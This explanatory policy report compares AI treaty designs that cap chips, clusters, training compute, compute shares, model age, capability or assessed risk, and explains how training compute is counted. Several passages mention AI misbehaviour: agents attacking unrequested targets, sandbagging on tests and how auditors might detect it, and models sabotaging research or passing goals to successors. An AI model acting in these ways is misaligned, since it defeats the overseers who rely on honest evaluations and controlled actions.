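# Limiting compute instead of capabilities in AI agreements

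## Why limit what goes into AI instead of what it can do

An international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) can limit the inputs to AI systems or their capabilities. An input limit restricts the resources that developers use to build or run AI, such as chips, computing power or training runs. For example, a treaty might forbid any training run above a stated number of arithmetic operations. A capability limit restricts what a system can do, whatever resources went into it. It might forbid any system that can break into well-defended computer networks without human help.

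Governments worry about what AI can do, and limiting compute addresses that only indirectly. Supporters of compute limits argue that states seldom accept a restriction unless they can check that their rivals observe it too, and that counting chips may be far easier than establishing what a rival's best model can do. Critics doubt that chip counts are a good enough guide to the danger.

### From chips to harm

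The chain begins with AI chips, specialised processors that train and run large models. Nvidia's H100 is a common one, and analysts often state amounts of hardware in H100-equivalents. Developers link thousands of chips into a cluster, a group that can work on one job. The cluster supplies compute: computing power for AI, which people count either in chips and hours or in operations performed. The usual unit for training is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as the multiplication of two numbers. FLOP/s is the rate per second. The total for a training run is a simple product:

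training compute = number of chips × FLOP/s per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds

A cluster of 20,000 chips, each rated at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s (roughly the H100's rating in a number format common in training), performs 8 × 10¹⁸ operations a second if the chips achieve 40% of their rated speed. At that rate, it needs about 145 days to reach 10²⁶ operations. A US executive order of October 2023 required developers to notify the government of models trained with more than that, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

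*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) names compute, data and algorithms as the technical inputs to AI, which skilled people combine. In a training run, the computing cluster passes data through a network of adjustable numbers called weights. For a language model, the data is mostly text, and the training algorithm compares the network's prediction of the next word with the actual next word, then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After a great many repetitions, the weights form a working model, stored in a file that anyone who holds it can copy.

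The first large training run is pretraining, and the further training that follows is post-training. Post-training includes reinforcement learning, in which developers reward successful attempts at a task. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that models learn at this stage to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants. Sastry and colleagues wrote in 2024 that such enhancements typically take much less compute than pretraining. They can still improve capabilities a great deal. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same prediction error after pretraining but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

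Inference means running a trained model to get outputs. A single copy may need only a few dozen chips, but a service with millions of users needs far more. By 2024, inference used most of the world's AI compute.

The link between compute and capability is empirical. Researchers find that a model's prediction error, or loss (L), falls as training compute (C) grows, roughly following the power law L = a·C⁻ᵇ, where a and b are constants fitted to a given architecture and algorithm. Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by the same proportion. Models with lower loss have generally been more capable, though skill at a particular task can jump unpredictably. Some researchers attribute these jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for nearly correct answers.

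A capability turns into a harm when somebody misuses it or when the system acts against its operators' wishes. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that a model's usefulness for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its developers' safeguards and how they test them. His earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), describes a system acting against its operators' wishes, in which a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. An input limit therefore applies several steps before the harm, while a capability limit applies closer to it but only once there is a model to test.

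### The argument for input limits

Sastry and colleagues, a group of nineteen from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities, supplied the main parts of the argument in 2024. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief from 2025, applied much the same reasoning to checks between states. Its premises are these:

1. Large-scale AI development needs a great deal of compute. By Sastry and colleagues' figures, the compute behind notable models doubled about every six months after 2010 and grew 350-million-fold in thirteen years. Chip performance per dollar doubled only every two to two and a half years, so developers kept up the pace by buying ever more chips. They would hardly spend on that scale if a small run did as well.

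2. Outsiders can detect and count compute. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, even before cooling. The largest data centres cover the area of several football fields, and their owners need permits and a large power supply. Inspectors can count the chips inside and look up their specifications. Human talent, which also goes into AI, has no comparable unit.

3. Governments can withhold compute, because few companies produce it. The UN board puts the share of the most advanced AI chips that one company, Taiwan's TSMC, manufactures at about 90%. Chips are also physical goods: while one developer occupies a chip's capacity, another can't use it. A published algorithm costs almost nothing to copy. The US government tried in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption method, and failed.

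4. A verifier can measure compute before a model exists. The size of a cluster puts a ceiling on what its owner could train in a given time. The UN board describes a scheme in which developers notify their government or an international body before a large run, and the companies that rent out compute verify the notice before they grant access. A capability test comes later, when the weights already exist and someone could copy or steal them.

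Supporters conclude that a verifier can enforce an input limit without frontier expertise, meaning the knowledge and models that only the leading AI developers have at a given time. Counting chips and reading power meters are ordinary engineering work, while judging an unfamiliar model is harder. The UN board observes that even developers struggle to verify many properties of their own models, and that current techniques for examining a model's inner workings can't reliably prove anything about it to another party. By contrast, the board lists the amount of compute, and how it is divided between training and inference, among the things that parties could verify now or in the near future.

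The claim that a verifier needs no frontier expertise looks more plausible for measuring how much hardware exists than for checking what it is doing. Finding a data centre is easier than learning what runs inside it, which Sastry and colleagues say would require the owner to monitor and report workloads and separate AI from everything else. They also acknowledge that a state could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, though as of 2024 nobody had demonstrated this for an AI supercomputer. Chip supply can also spread, and they mention the 7-nanometre chip that Chinese industry produced for Huawei's phones despite US export controls. Between geopolitical rivals, the hardware would need protection against tampering, according to the UN board. Experts disagree about building verification into the chips themselves, with the most optimistic estimating two years and tens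 of millions of dollars and others considering it impossible.

### Two objections

A limit on training compute becomes less effective with algorithmic progress, the fall over time in the training compute that a given capability requires. As developers find better algorithms or data, the same number of operations yields a stronger model. If the requirement halved every year, a limit at one-eighth of today's requirement would keep a capability out of reach for three years, after which a developer could reach it while complying with the limit. Sastry and colleagues accept that regulators would have to change compute thresholds (the amounts of training compute above which a rule applies) as algorithms and hardware improve. They give the Transformer, the network design behind modern language models, as an example of an advance that took no unusual amount of data or compute to invent. Algorithmic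 progress may also speed up. Lorica reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries.

Critics also object that compute is a poor proxy, or measurable stand-in, for danger. Sastry and colleagues themselves call training compute only a "high-level proxy" for capabilities, and they note that specialised systems have shown impressive abilities in some domains with far less compute than frontier models use. The 2023 executive order allowed for this by setting the reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data at 10²³ operations, a thousandth of the general threshold. Improvements made after pretraining could also change what a model can do while adding little to its total compute. Conversely, a compute limit would catch a very large model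 even if it were harmless in the hands of a careful developer. The machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker has made this kind of criticism of compute thresholds in particular.

### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

No major initiative of 2026 includes a limit on inputs, judging by its backers' public descriptions. Most of the initiatives concern "pacing", a word that spread in July with the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). In it, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but they didn't name a quantity to restrict. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take pacing to mean control over when AIs above a specified capability level arrive. Under that definition the goal concerns capability,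 but the means could still be a limit on inputs. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complained in November that no one knows what pacing means in practice.

Company leaders took up the idea on 12 September, when the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed slower development within a nine-hour span (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Amodei's plan that month had three steps: outside evaluators with employee-like access to each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. The outline mentions limits on the rate of unchecked progress but doesn't specify an amount of compute, and Amodei adds that pacing does not mean halting model training.

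The proposals have since become more specific, but they still do not limit compute. The legislation that Amodei outlined on 30 November, summarised by Parekh (2026) in *AI*, would include capability thresholds and a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. Anthropic has also postponed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks. This restrains an input, but it is voluntary and covers only one run at one company. Pachocki, for OpenAI, proposed common limits based on perplexity, a way of expressing a model's loss. Perplexity is a property of the trained model, so a limit on it would be a capability limit. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support the idea as one part of a pacing regime but warn that developers could game the measure.

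The White House has taken a different approach. On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary and covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." According to *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (TechSpot, 2026), Trump paired the accord with support for building more data centres, which would expand the input that a compute limit would restrain.

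Britain's plan is international from the start, but it is at an earlier stage. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the UK Prime Minister's Office announced on 30 November that the country would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The concrete step Amodei mentions between the US and China is a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

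US export controls already limit one input to AI by restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China, as they have since October 2022. But the US imposes these controls on China, and neither country agrees to limit its own compute under them. Proposals for limits that developers or states would accept for themselves come mainly from researchers. For example, Larsen and Dean (2026) suggest in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that AI companies devote at most 15% of their compute to making their models more capable.

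## Choosing what the agreement limits

Published proposals for AI agreements restrict at least seven different quantities: the chips a party owns or produces, the size of the clusters it may run unmonitored, the compute used in a single training run, the share of a company's compute that goes into improving its models, the age of the models that help with its AI research, the measured capability of a model, and the assessed risk of a developer's activities. The list runs roughly from the easiest to measure to the hardest. A chip count is only loosely related to danger, while a risk assessment addresses danger directly but relies on expert judgement. A risk limit may also be easier to evade, because a company may only have to mislead an assessor, whereas a state that breaks a chip limit has to hide equipment.

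### Chips and clusters

A limit on chips applies to the hardware a party owns, imports or makes. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a version modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, in which a state could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. An agreement could also cap chip production, but Koopmanschap and Barten found such caps in only two of the eight detailed proposals they compared in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026). Seven of the eight included a register of chip locations.

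A cheater would have to hide either a factory or the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for frontier chips is infeasible for now because it would have to be so large and complex. Existing chips are easier to lose track of. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, and attributed another 1.12 million to China. That leaves more than three million with smaller companies or unknown owners.

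The number of chips is a rough measure of danger, because the same chip can be used to train a new model or answer customers' questions, or can sit idle. But unlike caps on the other quantities, a cap on chips restrains all uses of AI at once, including research by existing models, and the verifier doesn't need to know what the chips are computing.

A cap on chips also limits what a party could do if it abandoned the agreement. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, by the research organisation Forethought, makes this point against an AI Futures Project plan that restricts the use of compute but lets companies and countries keep accumulating it. Forethought argues that a single project could secretly use its spare chips, apply algorithms the agreement had banned, and have superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) within a week. A cap low enough to rule this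 out would also remove chips that could have done harmless work.

A milder rule limits the size of the clusters that may run outside monitored sites, without restricting chip ownership. The verifier adds up the speed of chips that sit together or share a fast connection. The most detailed example comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit whose researchers believe that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets the limit at sixteen H100-equivalents, an amount of hardware that cost about $500,000 in 2025 and that few individuals own.

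A cheater could get round a cluster limit by scattering chips across many small sites and linking them over the internet. To address this, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) amends the limit's definition to count the chips' memory as well as their speed. Cluster size is a poor measure of danger, but limiting it makes the limit on training runs enforceable. Sixteen H100s would need about two years to complete a training run that MIRI's draft forbids, so the verifier can ignore smaller clusters. These limits become less effective if dangerous models come to need much less compute, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden clusters to be the first check to fail in that case.

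### Compute per training run

Most draft agreements limit the number of operations used to train one model. A developer could break such a limit without hiding its hardware, by claiming that chips used for training are serving customers or by reporting one long run as several short ones. It could also train on a cluster that the verifier doesn't know about.

The amount of compute used to train a model tracks danger more closely than a chip count does, since it concerns a particular model and models trained with more compute have generally been more capable. The objections about algorithmic progress and poor proxies still apply. A cap on training compute also doesn't limit inference, so a developer could run a permitted model on any amount of hardware. It doesn't limit research either. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, warns of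 a "software overhang" if an agreement delays training runs but lets the search for better algorithms continue. Unused improvements would accumulate and cause a burst of progress when the next run goes ahead. Rivals could steal those improvements in the meantime.

### The MIRI agreement

The MIRI draft of November 2025 puts a training cap at the centre of a much larger structure. The United States and China lead a coalition of states and form its Executive Council, which other powers might join later. The council acts only by consensus, and each member can veto decisions by the technical body that runs the system day to day. The head of that body can change a threshold immediately if delay would create a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it.

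The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, requires approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and allows smaller ones without permission. For runs that need approval, American and Chinese inspectors would both be present at the site, and either could refuse. The technical body can make exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, subject to the council's veto.

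The cap depends on control of the hardware. Within 120 days, each party would have to place every cluster larger than sixteen H100-equivalents in a declared facility open to inspection. Owners would keep their chips, and a large data centre could stay where it was. The owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a bigger facility and use it remotely, as cloud customers already do. The coalition would track new chips from the factory to a declared site. If inspectors couldn't establish what a facility was computing, its operator would have to switch the chips off. The council could also limit annual chip production, so that no party could stockpile chips and then withdraw.

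States outside the coalition would find it hard to buy chips or chipmaking machines, which gives them a reason to join. If a state tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, disrupt the project. The draft also restricts research into better training methods, because these would let developers build more capable systems without exceeding a fixed cap.

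People could keep using existing models, though a lower cap would apply to training them further. The draft allows this partly because many of the models could not be recalled. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10²⁴ operations, and developers had released the weights of many of them. Scher and colleagues also judged in August 2025 that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence. They accept that once models can do a substantial part of AI research, an agreement has to control inference as well as training, using more intrusive measures. This is a serious problem for the draft in late 2026, when the open letter from AI companies' employees is about automating AI development.

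Scher and colleagues would rather restrict training by the capabilities of the resulting system, but nobody can confidently predict these before training, so they settle for compute as "an available proxy". They acknowledge that the agreement would mean forgoing useful AI, giving up the American lead and imposing costs on industry, possibly for decades, and that there is no political will for it yet.

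### Three other treaty designs

Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a simpler global compute cap in 2023. Developers using more than 10²¹ operations would have to show that they follow safeguards, such as outside audits and information security. The treaty would prohibit systems above 10²⁴ operations, including possessing or using them. The ban on possession and use is stricter than the MIRI draft, and probably unenforceable for models whose weights are already public. The text also bans human-level AI and superintelligence by name, which is a capability limit, but it contains no test for either, so enforcement would depend mostly on the compute thresholds.

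Miotti and Wasil leave much of the enforcement for later. States would report their own large concentrations of hardware and promise to negotiate over an inspection agency. The parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of such proposals, discusses this provision.

Scholefield and colleagues recommend their own design, the conditional AI safety treaty, in which compute plays a smaller part. Developers could cross the compute threshold, but doing so would subject the model to audits. National AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, would set the threshold and evaluate each model above it at intervals during development, with access to its inner workings. If they found an unacceptable risk, the state would have to ensure that development paused.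 Accredited private auditors could examine the developer's security and management. The rules would cover both military and civilian models, with no exemption for an international research laboratory, which several other drafts would create.

A badly chosen threshold does less harm in this design because a large but harmless model can pass its audit and proceed, though a small but dangerous one still goes unaudited. Above the threshold, the treaty limits assessed risk rather than compute, so it can only be as good as the assessments. Scholefield and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows how to make evaluations valid, reliable and comprehensive.

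In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, proposes capping both the total amount of compute and its speed. No more than 10²⁷ operations could go into any output of a model, and no model could run faster than 10²⁰ FLOP/s. This speed corresponds to roughly 100,000 H100s, and a cluster running at that rate would perform 10²⁷ operations in 116 days. The speed limit applies to connected systems of models as well as single ones, and it limits inference, which a training cap does not.

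Aguirre's total also includes compute that developers don't usually report, such as the compute used to prepare the training data. For a distilled model, which is a small model trained on a larger one's outputs, the total includes the compute used to train the larger one. Without that rule, a developer could transfer much of a large model's ability into a small one and declare only the compute used to train the small one. Enforcement would rely partly on the chips. Any cluster able to exceed 10¹⁸ FLOP/s would report its activity to a remote "governor" and need regular permission to continue, so a cheater would have to defeat the hardware's security or obtain chips without it.

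Aguirre admits that his caps are crude, because compute is only a rough guide to capability, and capability only a rough guide to risk. Unless the caps were quite low, they probably wouldn't prevent AI powerful enough to disrupt society. He would therefore regulate systems below the caps by their autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system strong in all three would need official approval before training, and before release its developer would have to make a case that the risk was acceptably small. Strict liability for harm would apply to the most dangerous kinds. His cap on total compute is a thousand times higher than MIRI's limit on training. MIRI wants to stop general AI from becoming more capable, while Aguirre mainly wants the caps to prevent superintelligence and would leave other risks to regulation.

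### Limits on how companies use their compute

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has shifted its focus from individual training runs to everything a company does with its chips. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues set out four options for pacing AI development in the United States, ordered from easiest to hardest. They think these options are also promising for an international agreement.

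The simplest option is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including models companies use only internally. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to spend all their compute on inference for outside customers. To cheat, a company would have to disguise research as customers' work or move it to unreported chips. Lifland and colleagues regard the pause as a stopgap until there are rules under which training can resume.

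A second option is to set minimum shares of compute for certain uses, for example 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable. Auditors would count the chip-hours used for each purpose, but they would struggle to tell safety research from capabilities research because the two can look much alike. Lifland and colleagues would avoid this problem by requiring companies to publish the code and results from the safety share, with limited exceptions. A company that used that share for capabilities research would pay for all of it and share the benefit with its competitors. Lifland and colleagues would start the safety share at about 5%, small enough to be tolerable even if all of it went into capabilities, and raise it once the arrangement worked.

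Limiting the share of compute spent on capabilities affects the pace of progress, so it addresses the danger more directly than limiting the total number of chips. But under a 5% limit, a company that doubled its hardware could legally double the compute it spends on capabilities. In Lifland and colleagues' modelling, a constant share also causes most of its delay while models are still relatively weak. They would prefer the delay to come later, when mistakes are more dangerous and more capable AIs can help with safety work.

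The third option comes closer to that. Companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training some time earlier, perhaps nine months. The rule has little effect when progress is slow, because a nine-month-old model is nearly as good as a new one, but it holds companies back more when progress is fast and the old model is far behind. The lag would also delay when a model could sabotage research or pass on its own goals to its successor. The date is easy to state, but auditors would have to look at what newer models were doing and decide whether it counted as AI research. A company that cheated would hide a new model's contribution, for instance by having it do the work through an outside customer's account. Lifland and colleagues recommend either the lag or the minimum shares, but not both.

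### Measured capability and assessed risk

An agreement could replace the model's age with a test score. Lifland and colleagues mention this as a more complicated form of the lag, perhaps using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. They would mainly use such scores to check whether the compute shares are working and adjust them if not. IFP, an American think tank, would use a capability to trigger a limit on inputs. If automated AI research crossed a set threshold, companies would have incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to uses such as inference and new applications. A capability threshold can also apply before a model exists. The campaign group PauseAI would cover any model whose developers expect it to exceed GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, but admits capabilities are hard to predict and the rule might be hard to enforce.

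A cheater can evade a capability limit without a secret data centre by training its model to do badly in tests, which researchers call sandbagging. Lifland and colleagues think auditors could probably detect this by training the model further on the tested tasks and having AI auditors search the company's research records for signs of sandbagging.

Test scores indicate danger more directly than any count of compute, but they are still an imperfect measure. Luca Righetti, whose argument Scholefield and colleagues report, says a model that fails a test for a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous, because answering questions about biology is not the same as helping a novice build a weapon. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes specifying rules well as an unsolved problem that is separate from checking compliance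 and includes developing better evaluations.

The AI Futures Project's last option is to limit risk directly. Several independent assessors with employee-level access would estimate the danger of a company's planned activities over a coming period, and the government would set a maximum for the weighted average of their estimates. An earlier proposal by Duncan Cass-Beggs and others also ranks development by risk, but without using numbers. Only an international laboratory could develop models above a "tolerable" level of risk, and nobody could exceed an "unacceptable" level until adequate safety mechanisms existed.

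Lifland and colleagues suggest a maximum existential risk of 1% per company per month, which still allows a large total risk. In their example, three leading companies take about eighteen months to get from AI that fully automates coding to AI that beats top experts at virtually everything. At 1% a month each, the combined risk over that time is about 42% (1 − 0.99⁵⁴). They assume a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover if development proceeds at full speed, and think regulation might reduce it to around 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. They call this level of risk enormously high and contrast it with American aviation rules, which allow a catastrophic failure once in a billion flight hours. It reflects what one country could achieve alone, so an international agreement could reasonably require a lower risk.

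### Why the proxies come first

Lifland and colleagues call the pause, the compute shares and the model lag imperfect proxies because pacing is meant to reduce risk, and delay is only one way to do that. If a company catches its model trying to pass its own goals on to the next model, a slower schedule helps a little, but the company needs to withdraw the model and wait until it has a remedy. A risk ceiling rewards that response. It also gives companies a reason to choose safer but less efficient designs, and lets them move faster where they can show that the danger is small.

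Lifland and colleagues still put the proxies first, because a government could introduce them with little preparation and check them against numbers. A risk ceiling needs competent assessors, and there aren't yet enough of them. Companies would also press the assessors for favourable estimates. The ceiling is easier to abuse, too. A hostile government could pressure assessors to punish a firm it disliked, and the firm couldn't prove that their judgement was biased, whereas a compute share applies equally to every frontier company. Lifland and colleagues worry that a poor version of the ceiling could crowd out rules that are harder to game.

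The case for starting with countable limits looks even stronger between states, at least at first. Washington and Beijing would have to agree on the assessors, and they would probably want to see more of each other's work than a domestic regulator needs. An agreement that nobody had prepared for might even require each country to shut down most of its AI chips for a while. But Lifland and colleagues expect American pacing alone to give at most about a year before China catches up, unless China regulates too, while an agreement could give years or decades. That would leave time to develop a risk-based system while the simpler limits are in force.

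Drafters who prefer one of the later quantities will probably need the earlier ones anyway. Lifland argues that nearly every pacing rule short of switching off the chips depends on a verified inventory of a company's compute and how it is used, because a cheater can always break the rule on unmonitored hardware. Auditors enforcing a nine-month lag, for example, must know that no newer model is doing research on any of the company's chips. Rules that only require safeguards also depend on this inventory, because someone has to be able to stop a company that ignores them. The table compares the seven quantities, assuming that the verifier has such an inventory or is trying to build one.

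| What the agreement limits | What the verifier counts | What a cheater has to hide | How closely it tracks danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips owned or produced | Chips in stock and factory output | Chips or a factory | Loosely, though it restrains every use of AI |
| Size of unmonitored clusters | Combined speed, and perhaps memory, of linked chips | A large cluster, or the links between small ones | Very loosely; its main use is to support a cap on training |
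| Compute per training run | Operations used to train a model | The real purpose of known chips, or a secret cluster | Moderately; ignores better algorithms and later inference |
| Share of compute spent on improving models | Chip-hours for each purpose | Capabilities research under another label | Moderately; affects the pace of progress but sets no ceiling |
| Age of models used for AI research | Date training ended, and what newer models are doing | A newer model's part in the research | Fairly closely if AI drives progress, otherwise little |
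| Measured capability | Test scores | The model's real ability, or the model itself | Closely if the tests are valid, but ignores safeguards |
| Assessed risk | Assessors' probability estimates | Evidence that would raise the estimate | Most closely in principle; depends on the assessors |

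## Defining the unit and setting the threshold

A ban on training runs above 10²⁴ operations means little until the parties agree on which operations to count. The same model may fall well below the limit under one set of rules and exceed it several times over under another. The EU's AI Act of 2024 attaches extra duties to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, so the European Commission published detailed rules for developers to work out whether they have crossed that line, in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

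### Two ways to count

One method starts from the design of the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are the model's weights, and the tokens are the words or fragments of words in its training data. For each token, every parameter takes part in about two operations (a multiplication and an addition) when the network makes its prediction, and about four more when the training algorithm works back through the network to find how each weight should change. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

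The token count has to include repeats. In one of the Commission's examples, a developer had 61 billion tokens but trained the model on them 164 times, for a total of about 10 trillion. The formula also assumes that every parameter is used for every token. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the formula should count only those. For a model that has 600 billion parameters but uses 40 billion per token, entering the total would overstate the compute fifteenfold.

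The other method calculates compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the peak speed of each, the utilisation (the share of that speed achieved) and the running time in seconds. A thousand H100s, each running at 40% of its 10¹⁵ FLOP/s peak, perform 4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. They reach 10²⁴ operations in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, and would take six months to train the 70-billion-parameter model.

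The two methods should roughly agree, but utilisation is easy to misjudge. Another of the European Commission's examples is a language model with a billion parameters, trained for 370,000 H100 chip-hours. Assuming 50% utilisation, the Commission puts its training compute at 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. By the first formula, the model would have to process about 108 trillion tokens to use that much compute, three times as many as any other model on the Commission's list. More likely, the chips ran far below half their peak speed, or some of the hours went to other work.

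Part of any gap between the methods can also be real computation that a hardware-based count includes but the parameter-based formula leaves out. To save memory, developers often have the chips discard intermediate results and recalculate them later, which can increase the number of operations by up to a third.

The Commission accepts any method that a developer believes is accurate to within 30%. A developer that reports 8 × 10²⁴ operations may therefore have used 1.04 × 10²⁵, slightly more than the threshold. This hardly matters when crossing the threshold only triggers extra duties. But under a ban, the parties would have to decide whether a run is legal when the best estimate is below the limit but the top of the error range is above it. Applying the limit to the top of the range would be safer and reward developers for measuring carefully.

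### What goes into the total

Most of the disagreement is about work done before or after the main training run. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, recommends counting by default everything that directly changes the weights of a deployed model, with a list of specific exceptions. That approach seems right for a treaty too, because an unforeseen training technique would count until the parties agreed to exempt it.

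Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, would go further and count nearly all the compute a developer uses to produce the finished system. They worry that a narrow definition lets developers move work from the official training run into a category that doesn't count. The table compares their principles with the Commission's rules.

| Activity | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
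|---|---|---|
| Post-training | Counts | Counts, unless it only reduces risks to society |
| Generating synthetic data | Counts, including rejected samples, unless the data is public | Counts, unless the data was already open and free |
| Training the larger model used for distillation | Does not count | Counts, unless that model was already open and free |
| Failed experiments and discarded runs | Do not count | Count |
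| Repeating calculations to save memory | Does not count | Counts |
| Earlier training of a model used as a starting point | Counts | Counts, unless that model was already open and free |

**Post-training.** Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, would count post-training only when it exceeds 15% of the compute used in the original training. They reason that training the same model repeatedly gives losses that vary by about 1%, so an improvement must reach about 2% to be confidently considered real. In the scaling law they use, loss falls with compute to the power of 0.15, so a 2% improvement takes 0.98^(−1/0.15) = 1.144 times as much compute, an increase of 14.4% that they round up to 15%. They also argue that a lower limit would be hard to administer because fine-tuning (further training on specialised data) is cheap and extremely common.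 At the end of 2024, the website Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models.

However, post-training has large effects that loss does not measure, as the gap between GPT-4o and o3 shows. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves mention a method that greatly improved a model's performance on practical tasks using 0.1% to 1% as much compute as pretraining. A 15% allowance therefore looks too generous for a treaty. A small fixed allowance, the same for every model, would exempt hobbyists just as well.

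Developers increasingly train models on synthetic data, which is text generated by other models. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, a third of the compute needed to train on it, but developers often reject most of what they generate. The European Commission includes the rejected text in its count, so if a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 goes into the total. For example, suppose a 70-billion-parameter model generates 150 trillion tokens, and the developer trains another model of the same size on 15 trillion of them. Generating the text takes 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, more than three times as many as the training run itself.

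The Commission leaves out public synthetic data because developers may be unable to tell it from other public text. A developer could therefore get around the rule by publishing its synthetic data before using it. Casper and colleagues suggest that regulators could still count anything the developer itself had released in, say, the six months before the project began.

The sharpest disagreement is over distilled models, which learn from a larger model called the teacher. Casper and colleagues think that accounting standards may be of very limited use if they leave out the teacher. They cite the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose V3 model became famous for a training budget of about $6 million. That figure excluded the cost of training R1, a stronger model from which V3 had partly learned. Casper and colleagues credited the Commission's draft guidelines with counting the teacher's training, but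 the final version expressly excludes it and counts only the compute used to generate synthetic data with the teacher.

Pistillo and Villalobos propose a compromise in which regulators would assume that distillation can save up to a factor of ten in compute, and adjust the count accordingly. Any fixed factor would be rough, because the savings in their examples vary widely. In one set of experiments, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold saving, while the MiniMA model used a fiftieth of its teacher's compute.

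If a treaty lets people keep using existing models but doesn't count a teacher model's training compute toward its student's total, it leaves the gap that Aguirre's rule on distilled models is meant to close. A permitted model trained with 10²⁶ operations could be used to train a much smaller one that stays under a 10²⁴ limit. Casper and colleagues' exemption for open models would leave part of this gap, since anyone can download models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations. They defend the exemption by arguing that open models are available to everyone anyway and that records of how they were made are often poor. This reasoning makes sense for a law that singles out companies for scrutiny, but less for a ban meant to stop anyone from building something stronger than what is already available.

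**Discarded runs.** The European Commission does not count experiments toward a model's training compute if they contribute only what researchers learn from them. Casper and colleagues would count them, though they admit that it is often unclear which model a piece of research belongs to. A treaty has less need to settle this than a product law does. The AI Act applies to models that reach the European market, so a failed run matters there only as part of a later product. A cap on training runs applies to each run separately, whether or not anyone uses the result. The treaty would need to add a discarded run's compute to a later run's total only if the developer reused its weights or data.

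Chips calculate faster when they store numbers less precisely. An H100's peak is about 989 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers and roughly double that with 8-bit numbers. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision, which is simple and probably the best a treaty could do. But anyone using the hardware method has to know the precision, because an inspector who assumes 16-bit arithmetic when the developer used 8-bit would miss about half of the compute.

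The AI Act refers to floating-point operations, while the revoked US executive order covered "integer or floating-point operations". Developers can train models partly with integer (whole-number) operations, so a treaty that mentioned only FLOP would encourage them to switch to these.

**Models built on other models.** If a company starts from existing weights, the European Commission adds the compute that went into them to the new model's total. Under a separate rule, an outsider who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the outsider can't find out or estimate the original figure, the cutoff is instead a third of the relevant legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for the most advanced class of model.

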